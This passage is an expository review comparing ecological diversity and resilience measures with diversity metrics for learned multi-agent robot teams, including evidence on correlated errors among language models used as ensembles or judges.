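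Their ecological test has a related weakness. It compared two communities of two agents each as a peak of demand moved round the circle. The agents were in the same place in the first community and on opposite sides in the second. Over sixteen versions of the demand, average productivity was 0.021 for the first and 0.049 for the second, on a scale where 1 means that all demand is met. The second community did better in every version, but both left much of the demand unmet. The skill curves were equally narrow in both communities, so the test compared two different specialists with two identical ones. It didn't include two identical generalists, which would never have been far from the demand. The researchers also didn't calibrate the model to ecological data, so the test shows that the model can reproduce a known pattern but doesn't show that it explains real grasslands.

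Good evidence supports the narrower claim that heterogeneity improves performance when the work is varied, resources are scarce, agents can combine their output, and no single agent can cover separate kinds of work.

### Comparing grasslands with robot teams

Plants and learned agents differ in the last of these conditions. A shallow-rooted grass can't grow deep roots where deep water is plentiful, so a meadow needs several species to use all its resources. A robot's policy can contain instructions for both red and blue objects, so a team of identical robots can do both jobs. Diverse policies become valuable when the robots have to do different things at the same time and can't tell from their observations which of them should do what.

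Ecologists and engineers also use different standards of comparison. When ecologists report a gain, they usually mean that a mixture produced more than the average of its species grown alone. An engineer can choose the best homogeneous team, so only a gain over that team matters. By this standard, the mixture that yielded 95 fails, and Cedar Creek is impressive mainly because many of its diverse plots produced more than the best monoculture.

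Finally, time affects diverse plots and diverse teams differently. At Cedar Creek, the advantage of diverse plots grew over the years. Teams with separate networks can also gain on homogeneous teams over time, but often because they started behind. A short training run can therefore make a heterogeneous team look worse than it would be after longer training. When the task rewards uniform behaviour, extra training can at most bring the heterogeneous team level with a homogeneous one.

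## How diversity affects resilience to disturbance

Diversity can protect a group against disturbance even if it doesn't raise average performance, provided that the members don't all fail together. This protection matters because a meadow with a high average yield may still fail in a drought, and a robot team that works well in the laboratory may fail when its sensors become unreliable.

### The insurance hypothesis

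In 1999, the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis. It holds that an ecosystem with many species is better protected against environmental change because some species do well when others do badly.

Suppose one grass yields 100 in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, while another yields 40 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 70 but varies widely from year to year. A field planted half with each yields 70 every year. If the grass that suits the weather spreads to three quarters of the field, the yield is 85 every year. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) report in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* that Yachi and Loreau's model produced both a steadier output and a higher average.

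Trees show a similar pattern. *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity* reports a large planting experiment in which having more species directly raised both average productivity and its variation over time. But having more species also made their good and bad years coincide less often, which cancelled out the extra variation.

### Redundancy and response diversity

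Functional redundancy means that several species can do the same job. A meadow with several nitrogen-fixing species can lose one to disease and keep the others, but a drought could still kill them all if they have shallow roots.

The meadow therefore also needs response diversity. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, define this as the diversity of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. The species in a well-insured group share an effect trait but differ in their response traits. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* calls species "truly redundant" if they do the same job and respond alike, and predicts low resilience for a group of such species.

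Pitzer and colleagues tested the insurance hypothesis in German grasslands. They used records from 150 plots to find how the abundance of 96 plant species changed with the intensity of mowing, grazing and fertilising. With more intensive use, 47 species became more common, 39 became less common and 10 showed no consistent trend. They expressed the difference between each pair of species' response curves as a distance between 0 and 1. To measure a community's response diversity, they calculated functional dispersion from these distances instead of from traits.

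They then cut turf from 39 plots, divided each piece into four and moved the 156 pieces to a garden, where they varied the mowing and fertiliser. After two years, greenness, a common proxy for plant productivity, had changed less in the pieces with higher response diversity, even though these pieces had lost more species without replacing them. However, the researchers measured greenness in June the first time and in August the second, so the change includes a seasonal difference.

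Response diversity gives less protection against a single shock. Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2025), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, simulated 14,175 communities of ten species. The temperature fell from 22°C to 15°C for a while and then recovered. Response diversity was linked to high stability only when the species didn't compete. The average response of the species predicted stability whether they competed or not. The researchers also analysed 134 real experiments with disturbances such as droughts, floods and pollution. Again the average response predicted stability, and response diversity had no significant effect. (Part of the link with the average response is arithmetic, because a community's biomass is the sum of its species' biomass.)

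Whether response diversity improves resilience depends on the type of disturbance. A species that prefers heat adds response diversity, but in a cold spell it only adds to the losses. If warm and cold spells alternate, it can make up for other species' losses during the warm ones.

### The effective number of independent members

The benefit of adding members to a group depends on how strongly their successes and failures are correlated. Suppose a group has n members, each member's performance has variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the group's total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

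σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent members would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent members:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
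| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The limit is 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a million members would be no steadier than two independent ones. Negative correlations make the average steadier. The two grasses have a correlation of −1, so their average doesn't vary at all. This effective number differs from a Hill number, which is 10 for ten equally common species even if they all fail in the same years.

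The formula applies to averages. If a job gets done as long as one member still works, the team fails only when all its members fail together, and correlations between pairs don't determine how likely that is. Suppose each of three robots fails on half of all days, and no two robots' failures are correlated. If the failures are fully independent, all three fail on one day in eight. But suppose instead that each day either all three fail or exactly one does, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. Every pair is still uncorrelated, yet all three now fail on one day in four. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine the chance of all members failing together in any group of three or more.

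### Noise and wind

Bettini and colleagues tested the resilience of simulated robot teams in two experiments. In the first, two physically identical robots joined by a rigid rod with an off-centre weight had to carry the rod through a gap in a wall and set it down in a given position. A homogeneous team and a heterogeneous team both learned to earn the maximum reward, but the heterogeneous team had a much higher System Neural Diversity (SND). The homogeneous robots could still play different roles because each could infer from its observations which end of the rod it was carrying.

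After training ended, the researchers added random errors to the robots' observations at ten noise levels, with 50 attempts at each. As the noise increased, the heterogeneous team's performance fell less than the homogeneous team's. This is probably because noise makes it harder for a homogeneous robot to infer its role, while a heterogeneous robot's role is built into its network.

The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each kind of team only three times. Their significance test compares attempts by already trained policies, so it is weak evidence that newly trained teams would differ in the same way.

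The second experiment used two robots of different shapes, which had to travel north at 0.5 m/s while staying a metre apart. The triangular robot could shield the round one from a headwind by moving in front of it. The team earned more reward when less wind hit the robots. The researchers ran the experiment 11 times, switching the wind on and off during training.

| Training rounds | Wind | Homogeneous team | Heterogeneous team |
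|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Off | Travels in its starting formation | Does the same, with low SND |
| 100–400 | On | Doesn't learn to shield | Learns to shield, and its reward and SND rise |
| 400–600 | Off | Earns the same reward as before the wind | Earns the same reward, but keeps the shielding formation |
| From 600 | On | Still doesn't shield | Reaches its maximum reward at once |

Between rounds 400 and 600, SND showed that one team was better prepared for the wind, but the rewards did not. Bettini and colleagues call this hidden preparation "latent resilience".

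SND alone couldn't have shown what the robots were prepared for, since useless differences between them could have produced the same value. The team also recovered from a disturbance it had already trained with, which is easier than coping with a new one. It kept the formation because doing so barely affected its performance in calm weather. If shielding had slowed the robots down, they might have unlearned it during further training without wind.

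Neither experiment shows that diversity itself was the cause. The heterogeneous teams had a separate network for each robot, and therefore more parameters. In the wind experiment, the homogeneous team also couldn't observe which robot was which, so it lacked the information to assign the roles. A better test would give the robots separate networks and compare teams held at different levels of SND, as Diversity Control does, or tell a homogeneous team which robot is which.

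The experiments also don't test the insurance hypothesis, because neither team had a spare robot. If the triangular robot had broken down, the round one would have lost its shield. Bettini and colleagues warn that highly specialised agents can't easily swap roles, so a team without redundancy may perform worse when one agent fails.

### Whether different models fail independently

Diversity insures a team against disturbance only if the robots that back each other up fail at different times. Two robots with separate networks may still have trained in the same simulator. If the simulated floors have more grip than real ones, both robots may slip on the first wet floor, however much their policies differ.

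Researchers have measured shared failures most extensively in language models, which often learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key.

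In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number of independent members to nine models from seven makers. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

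A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. If the models had erred independently on questions of similar difficulty, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

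Choosing models from different makers helped little. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different makers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may hardly reduce joint failures. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

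p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% gives 6.8%. In tests that read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate rose slightly.

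Other tasks show similar problems:

- On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best one. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three makers, which makes them worth 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but from another study, so the comparison is rough.
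- Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The difference rests on only 17 problems, but it is in the dangerous direction.

Many of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their remaining errors may overlap more. None of these studies measures how strongly robot policies' failures correlate, so an engineer would have to test that directly.

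### Measuring responses instead of actions

A diversity measure based on actions can miss weaknesses that robots share. Suppose an engineer wants two delivery robots that can back each other up, and has three to choose from. All three have a camera and a laser rangefinder, but each has learned to rely on only one of these sensors. The table shows how many parcels each robot delivers in an hour.

| Robot | Relies on | Passes obstacles on the | Normal conditions | Darkness | Glass walls |
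|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Camera | Left | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| B | Camera | Right | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| C | Laser | Left | 10 | 9 | 3 |

If A and C act identically in normal conditions, their SND calculated from normal runs is 0. SND is higher for A and B, which pass obstacles on different sides. Yet A and C are more resilient to disturbance. They deliver 11 parcels an hour in the dark and 12 among glass walls, while A and B deliver only 4 in the dark.

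Observations recorded in the dark would show that A and C act differently there, but not whether either still delivers parcels. SND also tends to fall when an engineer adds backups to equal groups, whether or not the backups share a weakness.

To measure response diversity, an engineer would also have to identify which agents can do the same job, choose a set of disturbances, and measure how much each disturbance changes each agent's performance. The distance between two agents would then be the difference between their patterns of change, and an existing index could summarise the distances. Pitzer and colleagues used functional dispersion to do this for plants, and Kunze and colleagues adapted Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity.

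The engineer would also have to decide whether to test agents alone or in their team. Kunze and colleagues distinguish a species' response in isolation from its response among competitors, and the two can be quite different. Similarly, a robot that copes with darkness when tested alone may still fail in a team if a stranded teammate blocks the corridor.

Choosing which disturbances to test is the hardest part because nobody knows which ones will occur. *Measuring the response diversity of ecological communities* suggests estimating a community's capacity to respond across a range of possible changes. Engineers can easily run many such tests in a simulator, but if the agents also trained there, the tests may leave out the conditions that the simulator models incorrectly.

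A high score would still not guarantee a resilient team. Suppose a fourth robot uses both sensors and delivers 8 parcels an hour, whether in the dark or among glass walls. Two copies of it would have no response diversity, yet they would deliver 16 parcels an hour in either condition, more than A and C.

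## Where the analogy between species and learned agents fails

Ecologists designed diversity indices for living things. Species form separate types, their populations grow and shrink without a designer, and field surveys miss some species. Ecologists can usually treat a species' traits as fixed during a survey and trace them to its ancestors. Engineers can apply the same formulas to learned agents, but each of these assumptions then fails to some degree.

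### Types without natural boundaries

Counting species makes sense because most animals and plants fall into fairly distinct clusters, which breeding within the species helps to maintain. Training has no comparable mechanism for keeping policies distinct. Balch expected differences between agents to vary continuously, so anyone who counts types of agent must first choose how different two agents have to be to count as separate types.

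Suppose four robots differ only in speed, at 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s. Robots count as one type if no two of them differ by more than a threshold.

| Threshold (m/s) | Types | Richness | Shannon entropy (bits) | Rao's quadratic entropy, using each type's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Four single robots | 4 | 2 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | A slow pair and a fast pair | 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | One group of four | 1 | 0 | 0 |

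The same team can be counted as having one, two or four types, depending on how the robots are grouped. Merging the robots into pairs halves the richness but lowers Rao's quadratic entropy by only 5%.

Bacteria don't divide neatly into species, so microbiologists have this problem too. They usually group DNA sequences that are at least 97% similar, a cut-off that *Optimizing the quality of clinical studies on oral microbiome* traces to a proposal from the 1990s. In *OTUs and ASVs Produce Comparable Taxonomic and Diversity from Shrimp Microbiota*, García-López, Cornejo-Granados and colleagues (2021) sorted the bacterial DNA from twelve shrimp in three ways. They found 4,968 types at 97% similarity and 11,541 at 99%. Denoising, which uses a statistical model of sequencing errors to identify real variants, gave 1,407.

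The choice of software can matter as much as the threshold. In *Metabarcoding free‐living marine nematodes using curated 18S and CO1 reference sequence databases*, one program found an average of 1,263 types at a 97% threshold and 6,212 at 99%. Another program found 245 and 303, and denoising gave 83.

García-López and colleagues dropped every type that never reached 0.1% of any sample, which brought their counts closer together. This left 533 types at 97%, 603 at 99% and 774 with denoising, which had given the fewest before the rare types were dropped. All three methods still detected the differences between organs and between ponds, so comparisons can be reliable even when the counts are not. Engineers can likewise compare several teams at one threshold, but they shouldn't drop rare types, because the only agent of its kind may have an essential role, such as goalkeeper.

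*Rapid Succession of Actively Transcribing Denitrifier Populations in Agricultural Soil*, a study of soil microbes, used outside information to choose the similarity threshold. The researchers raised the threshold until the number of known genera levelled off while the number of types kept climbing. Robots have no catalogue of genera, but an engineer could use jobs instead and stop raising the threshold when finer divisions no longer separate agents that do different jobs.

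The threshold affects richness, Shannon entropy, the Gini-Simpson index and all Hill numbers. Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE) uses all thresholds instead of a single one. Rao's quadratic entropy and System Neural Diversity (SND) can work directly from the distances between agents.

### Abundance as a design decision

The share of each species in a meadow results from growth, competition and weather, so it is evidence of which species do well there. In a robot team, the engineer often decides the shares. If an engineer builds a team of six scouts and two haulers, its Shannon entropy is 0.81 bits regardless of how well either type performs.

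If every agent has its own network and counts as its own type, abundance carries no information. Each of n agents has a share of 1/n, evenness is perfect, and every Hill number equals n. Enlarging the team from four agents to eight raises the entropy from 2 bits to 3, regardless of what the agents have learned.

Abundance is more informative when training determines how many agents take each role, as in Balch's soccer experiments. But a team as small as four agents can divide into roles in only five ways, with entropies of 0, 0.81, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits, so one agent's change of role can change the entropy substantially.

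One remedy is to weight behaviours by how much the team uses them, much as botanists measure ground cover instead of counting plants. If the robots spend 70% of their combined time searching, 20% carrying and 10% guarding, the Hill number of order 1 is 2.2 behaviours and the Hill number of order 2 is 1.9. Training can change these shares even if the number of robots stays the same.

The designer of a team chooses how many agents of each type it has, and this choice affects evenness indices, Shannon entropy, the Gini-Simpson index, Hill numbers above order 0, functional evenness and functional dispersion. It also affects SND and HSE, which normally give every agent equal weight, so adding two more scouts changes both values even if no policy changes.

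### Known agents, unknown situations

Ecologists use rarefaction and the Chao1 estimator because they rarely see every individual in a community. An engineer has a complete list of the robots, so these corrections are unnecessary and can mislead. If four robots each count as a separate type, Chao1 counts four species seen once and none seen twice. It then estimates 4 + (4 × 3)/2 = 10 types, although the team has only four.

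The engineer has to sample the situations that the robots may face. The recorded runs that Bettini and colleagues use to compute SND are an unbiased sample only of the situations that the test environment produces, weighted by how often it produces them.

Suppose two robots behave differently only after a battery runs low, which happens in one run in 100. An observer who watches 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing the difference, and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Recording more moments from the same 20 runs would not help if the battery never ran low in them.

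Chao1 could be useful here if the engineer applied it to situations instead of robots. Suppose she picks a random moment from each of 50 runs and finds 12 kinds of situation, including four that appear once and two that appear twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, so she has probably missed at least four kinds. She would still need a threshold for what counts as a new kind, and the estimate can't include situations that the simulator never generates.

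Gaps in the sample of situations affect every measure that uses behavioural distances, including SND, HSE and Rao's quadratic entropy. Rarefaction is still appropriate when researchers sample an agent's outputs, such as the factual claims of a language model.

### One network in several roles

An ecologist can describe a species with one row in a table of traits because a grass can't start fixing nitrogen, as clover does, when the soil lacks it. A neural network, however, can switch roles from one moment to the next. Amir and colleagues therefore distinguish neural heterogeneity, in which agents have different networks, from behavioural heterogeneity, in which they act differently.

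*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) uses the term "behavioural typing" for the way a shared network selects a role for each agent. In explicit typing, each agent's observation includes an identifying number. In inferred typing, the network determines the role from other observations.

An experiment with two robots of different mass on a line demonstrates inferred typing. The team's reward rises with the speed of its faster robot and falls with the energy the robots use, so the heavy robot should stay still. Both robots start at rest, and the shared network makes them push equally hard. The light robot gains speed faster, and the network can then use the difference in speed to assign the roles. When the researchers added errors of up to 0.3 to the observations, the heavy robot sometimes appeared to be the faster one and started pushing.

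Another experiment used two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor that was too narrow for them to pass, except at two recesses in the middle. Robots with separate networks learned within about 20 rounds of training that one of them should give way, while robots with a shared network needed about 300. In simulation, both teams completed all ten test runs within 15 seconds. With real robots, the team with separate networks did as well as in simulation, but the team with a shared network completed only five of ten runs within a minute, because errors in the measured speeds made the robots keep swapping roles.

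Inferred typing also requires a difference that the robots can observe. In one task, a large and a small robot had to pass through a large and a small gap. The robots' sizes didn't affect their observations, and with a shared network they never got through.

Giving an agent an identifying number removes the need to infer its role, but doesn't make the role easy to learn. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of team in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. The table shows the average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

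| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One network | One network with identifying numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A large enough network that receives each agent's identifying number can in principle represent any set of roles, so the low scores reflect a difficulty in training. Tessera and colleagues found that agents' updates conflicted. When two agents have similar observations but need different actions, an adjustment that improves one agent's behaviour can worsen the other's. Giving the network only the identifying number almost eliminated the conflict and raised the reward in the game of different actions, but most tasks require agents to observe their surroundings.

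Their alternative is a hypernetwork, a network that takes an agent's number and outputs the weights of that agent's policy network. In a task where four agents had to spread out, this single trained network reached about the same SND as separate networks. The simplest hypernetwork is a table with one row of weights for each agent, plus a row that all agents share. Without the shared row, it is equivalent to training separate networks, so the same team of four can be described as having either one network or four.

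SND has a similar ambiguity. Suppose one robot always pushes with a force of 1 and the other with −1. The table gives the results for three ways of producing this behaviour.

| Team | Trained networks | SND, number treated as part of the observation | SND, number treated as part of the policy | Average difference between the robots' actual actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, no identifying numbers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
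| Shared network with identifying numbers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared network with inferred roles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

SND and HSE can thus both be 0 for a team whose members do opposite things. Rao's quadratic entropy and the functional indices have the same problem if each network gets only one row in the table of traits. Researchers should state how they treat identifying numbers and report a measure of what the robots actually did. But a measure of differences in actions can't replace SND, since it can be high just because two copies of one policy face different situations.

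### Behaviour that changes over time

Species' traits usually change little during a survey, but a policy can change with every round of training, so a diversity value describes only the round in which it was measured. In the task with two gaps, Bettini and colleagues found that robots with separate networks became more similar as training continued. The robots needed to behave differently only while lining up with their gaps, and they gradually learned to act alike during the rest of the task.

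Measuring diversity throughout training is a simple remedy for this kind of change. It doesn't help when agents exchange roles during a single run, because SND and HSE assign one policy to each agent. Büchi and colleagues introduced Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD) in 2026 for such teams. It describes a distribution of behaviours without recording which agent performs which:

NMD = average of W₂(π(o), π′(o))

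Here π and π′ are behaviours drawn independently from the distribution, o is a random observation, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions. The behaviours can have unequal weights, and there can be more or fewer of them than there are agents. The "manifold" is the continuous space of behaviours that suit the task.

NMD is Rao's quadratic entropy with behaviours in place of species. If three quarters of the behaviour in use is attacking and one quarter is defending, and the distance between them is x, NMD is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 × x, or 0.375x. Büchi and colleagues estimate it from a sample of behaviours by averaging over distinct pairs, as SND averages over pairs of agents.

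If two robots swap jobs halfway through a run, NMD stays the same, which is right if only the mixture of behaviours matters. But NMD also has the same value for two robots that each know only one job. If one robot breaks down, its partner can take over its job in the first team but not in the second. An engineer who cares about breakdowns therefore still needs to know which jobs each agent can do.

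The estimate also pools behaviours from many simulated copies of the task. If both robots search in half of the copies and both carry in the other half, NMD is positive, although no team contains two different behaviours at once. In ecological terms, NMD measures gamma diversity here, while alpha diversity is at its minimum. Calculating NMD separately for each copy would show the lack of diversity within teams.

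The evidence that NMD improves training is limited. When Büchi and colleagues replaced it with SND in their method, the median completion rate fell from 96% to 85% in a navigation task and from 98% to 90% in a task where agents spread out to several targets. In a package-pushing task, the median hardly changed, but two of five training runs failed. Removing other parts of the method caused similar losses, so NMD isn't the only reason the method works.

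Changes in agents over time affect SND, HSE and any functional index that assumes one fixed set of traits per agent. NMD does not require fixed roles, but its value still changes as behaviours change.

### Shared checkpoints and family trees

Faith's phylogenetic diversity uses shared ancestry to estimate the variety of unmeasured features. Learned agents also have a common origin if engineers train them from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's parameters. One could draw a tree of checkpoints with rounds of training as branch lengths.

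Phylogenetic diversity measured in training rounds would be a poor guide to how differently robots behave. Suppose two robots share 100 rounds of training and then train separately for 200 rounds each. Their phylogenetic diversity is 100 + 200 + 200 = 500 rounds, but if they have the same goal, they may end up with nearly the same policy. Two other robots might share 290 rounds and train separately for only the last ten, which gives 290 + 10 + 10 = 310 rounds. If they have opposite goals, those ten rounds could still make them behave very differently.

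Agents' histories also don't have to form a tree. When agents share a hypernetwork, one agent's experience can change the policies of all the others, so their lineages never fully separate. A common origin may still help predict shared weaknesses, but separate origins don't guarantee that agents will fail independently, as the comparisons of language models from different companies showed.

Measuring behaviour directly is safer than estimating it from phylogenetic diversity, phylogenetic entropy or phylogenetic Hill numbers. Hierarchic social entropy (HSE) has the same formula as phylogenetic entropy, but its tree is based on present differences in behaviour rather than on descent.

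### Training instead of natural selection

Natural selection favours inherited traits that help organisms leave more offspring. A species can disappear if a better competitor takes its resources, and ecologists often explain lasting diversity by differences between species that reduce competition. In most of the teams described so far, agents don't reproduce or die, and an algorithm adjusts their parameters to increase a reward that an engineer chose.

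The ecological explanations therefore don't automatically apply to learned agents. In the team of four agents with a single goal, no competitor displaced the three redundant agents. A rare role also lasts only if the reward, the starting policies or a constraint on diversity maintains it.

In experiments by Bettini and colleagues, agents with separate networks became different where the task required it and otherwise learned the policy a shared network would have learned. They suggest that training itself regulates diversity well, but this is too optimistic as a general rule, since some of the diversity in Balch's foraging teams may have remained from their random start.

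Quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites are closer to biology, because their controllers descend from earlier ones. But their diversity lasts because the engineer has reserved a cell for each kind of behaviour. Other methods maximise a diversity index directly, so a high value is not evidence that the task required diversity.

To interpret a high or low diversity value, ecologists compare a community with random sets of species that could have lived there, but a trained team has no such pool of candidates. An engineer could instead train control teams on a similar task that doesn't require different roles. If their SND averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a team with an SND of 1.2 has a standardised effect size of 3.5. That effect size would be better evidence of learned specialisation than the SND value alone, and the same comparison would work for HSE, Rao's quadratic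 entropy and NMD.
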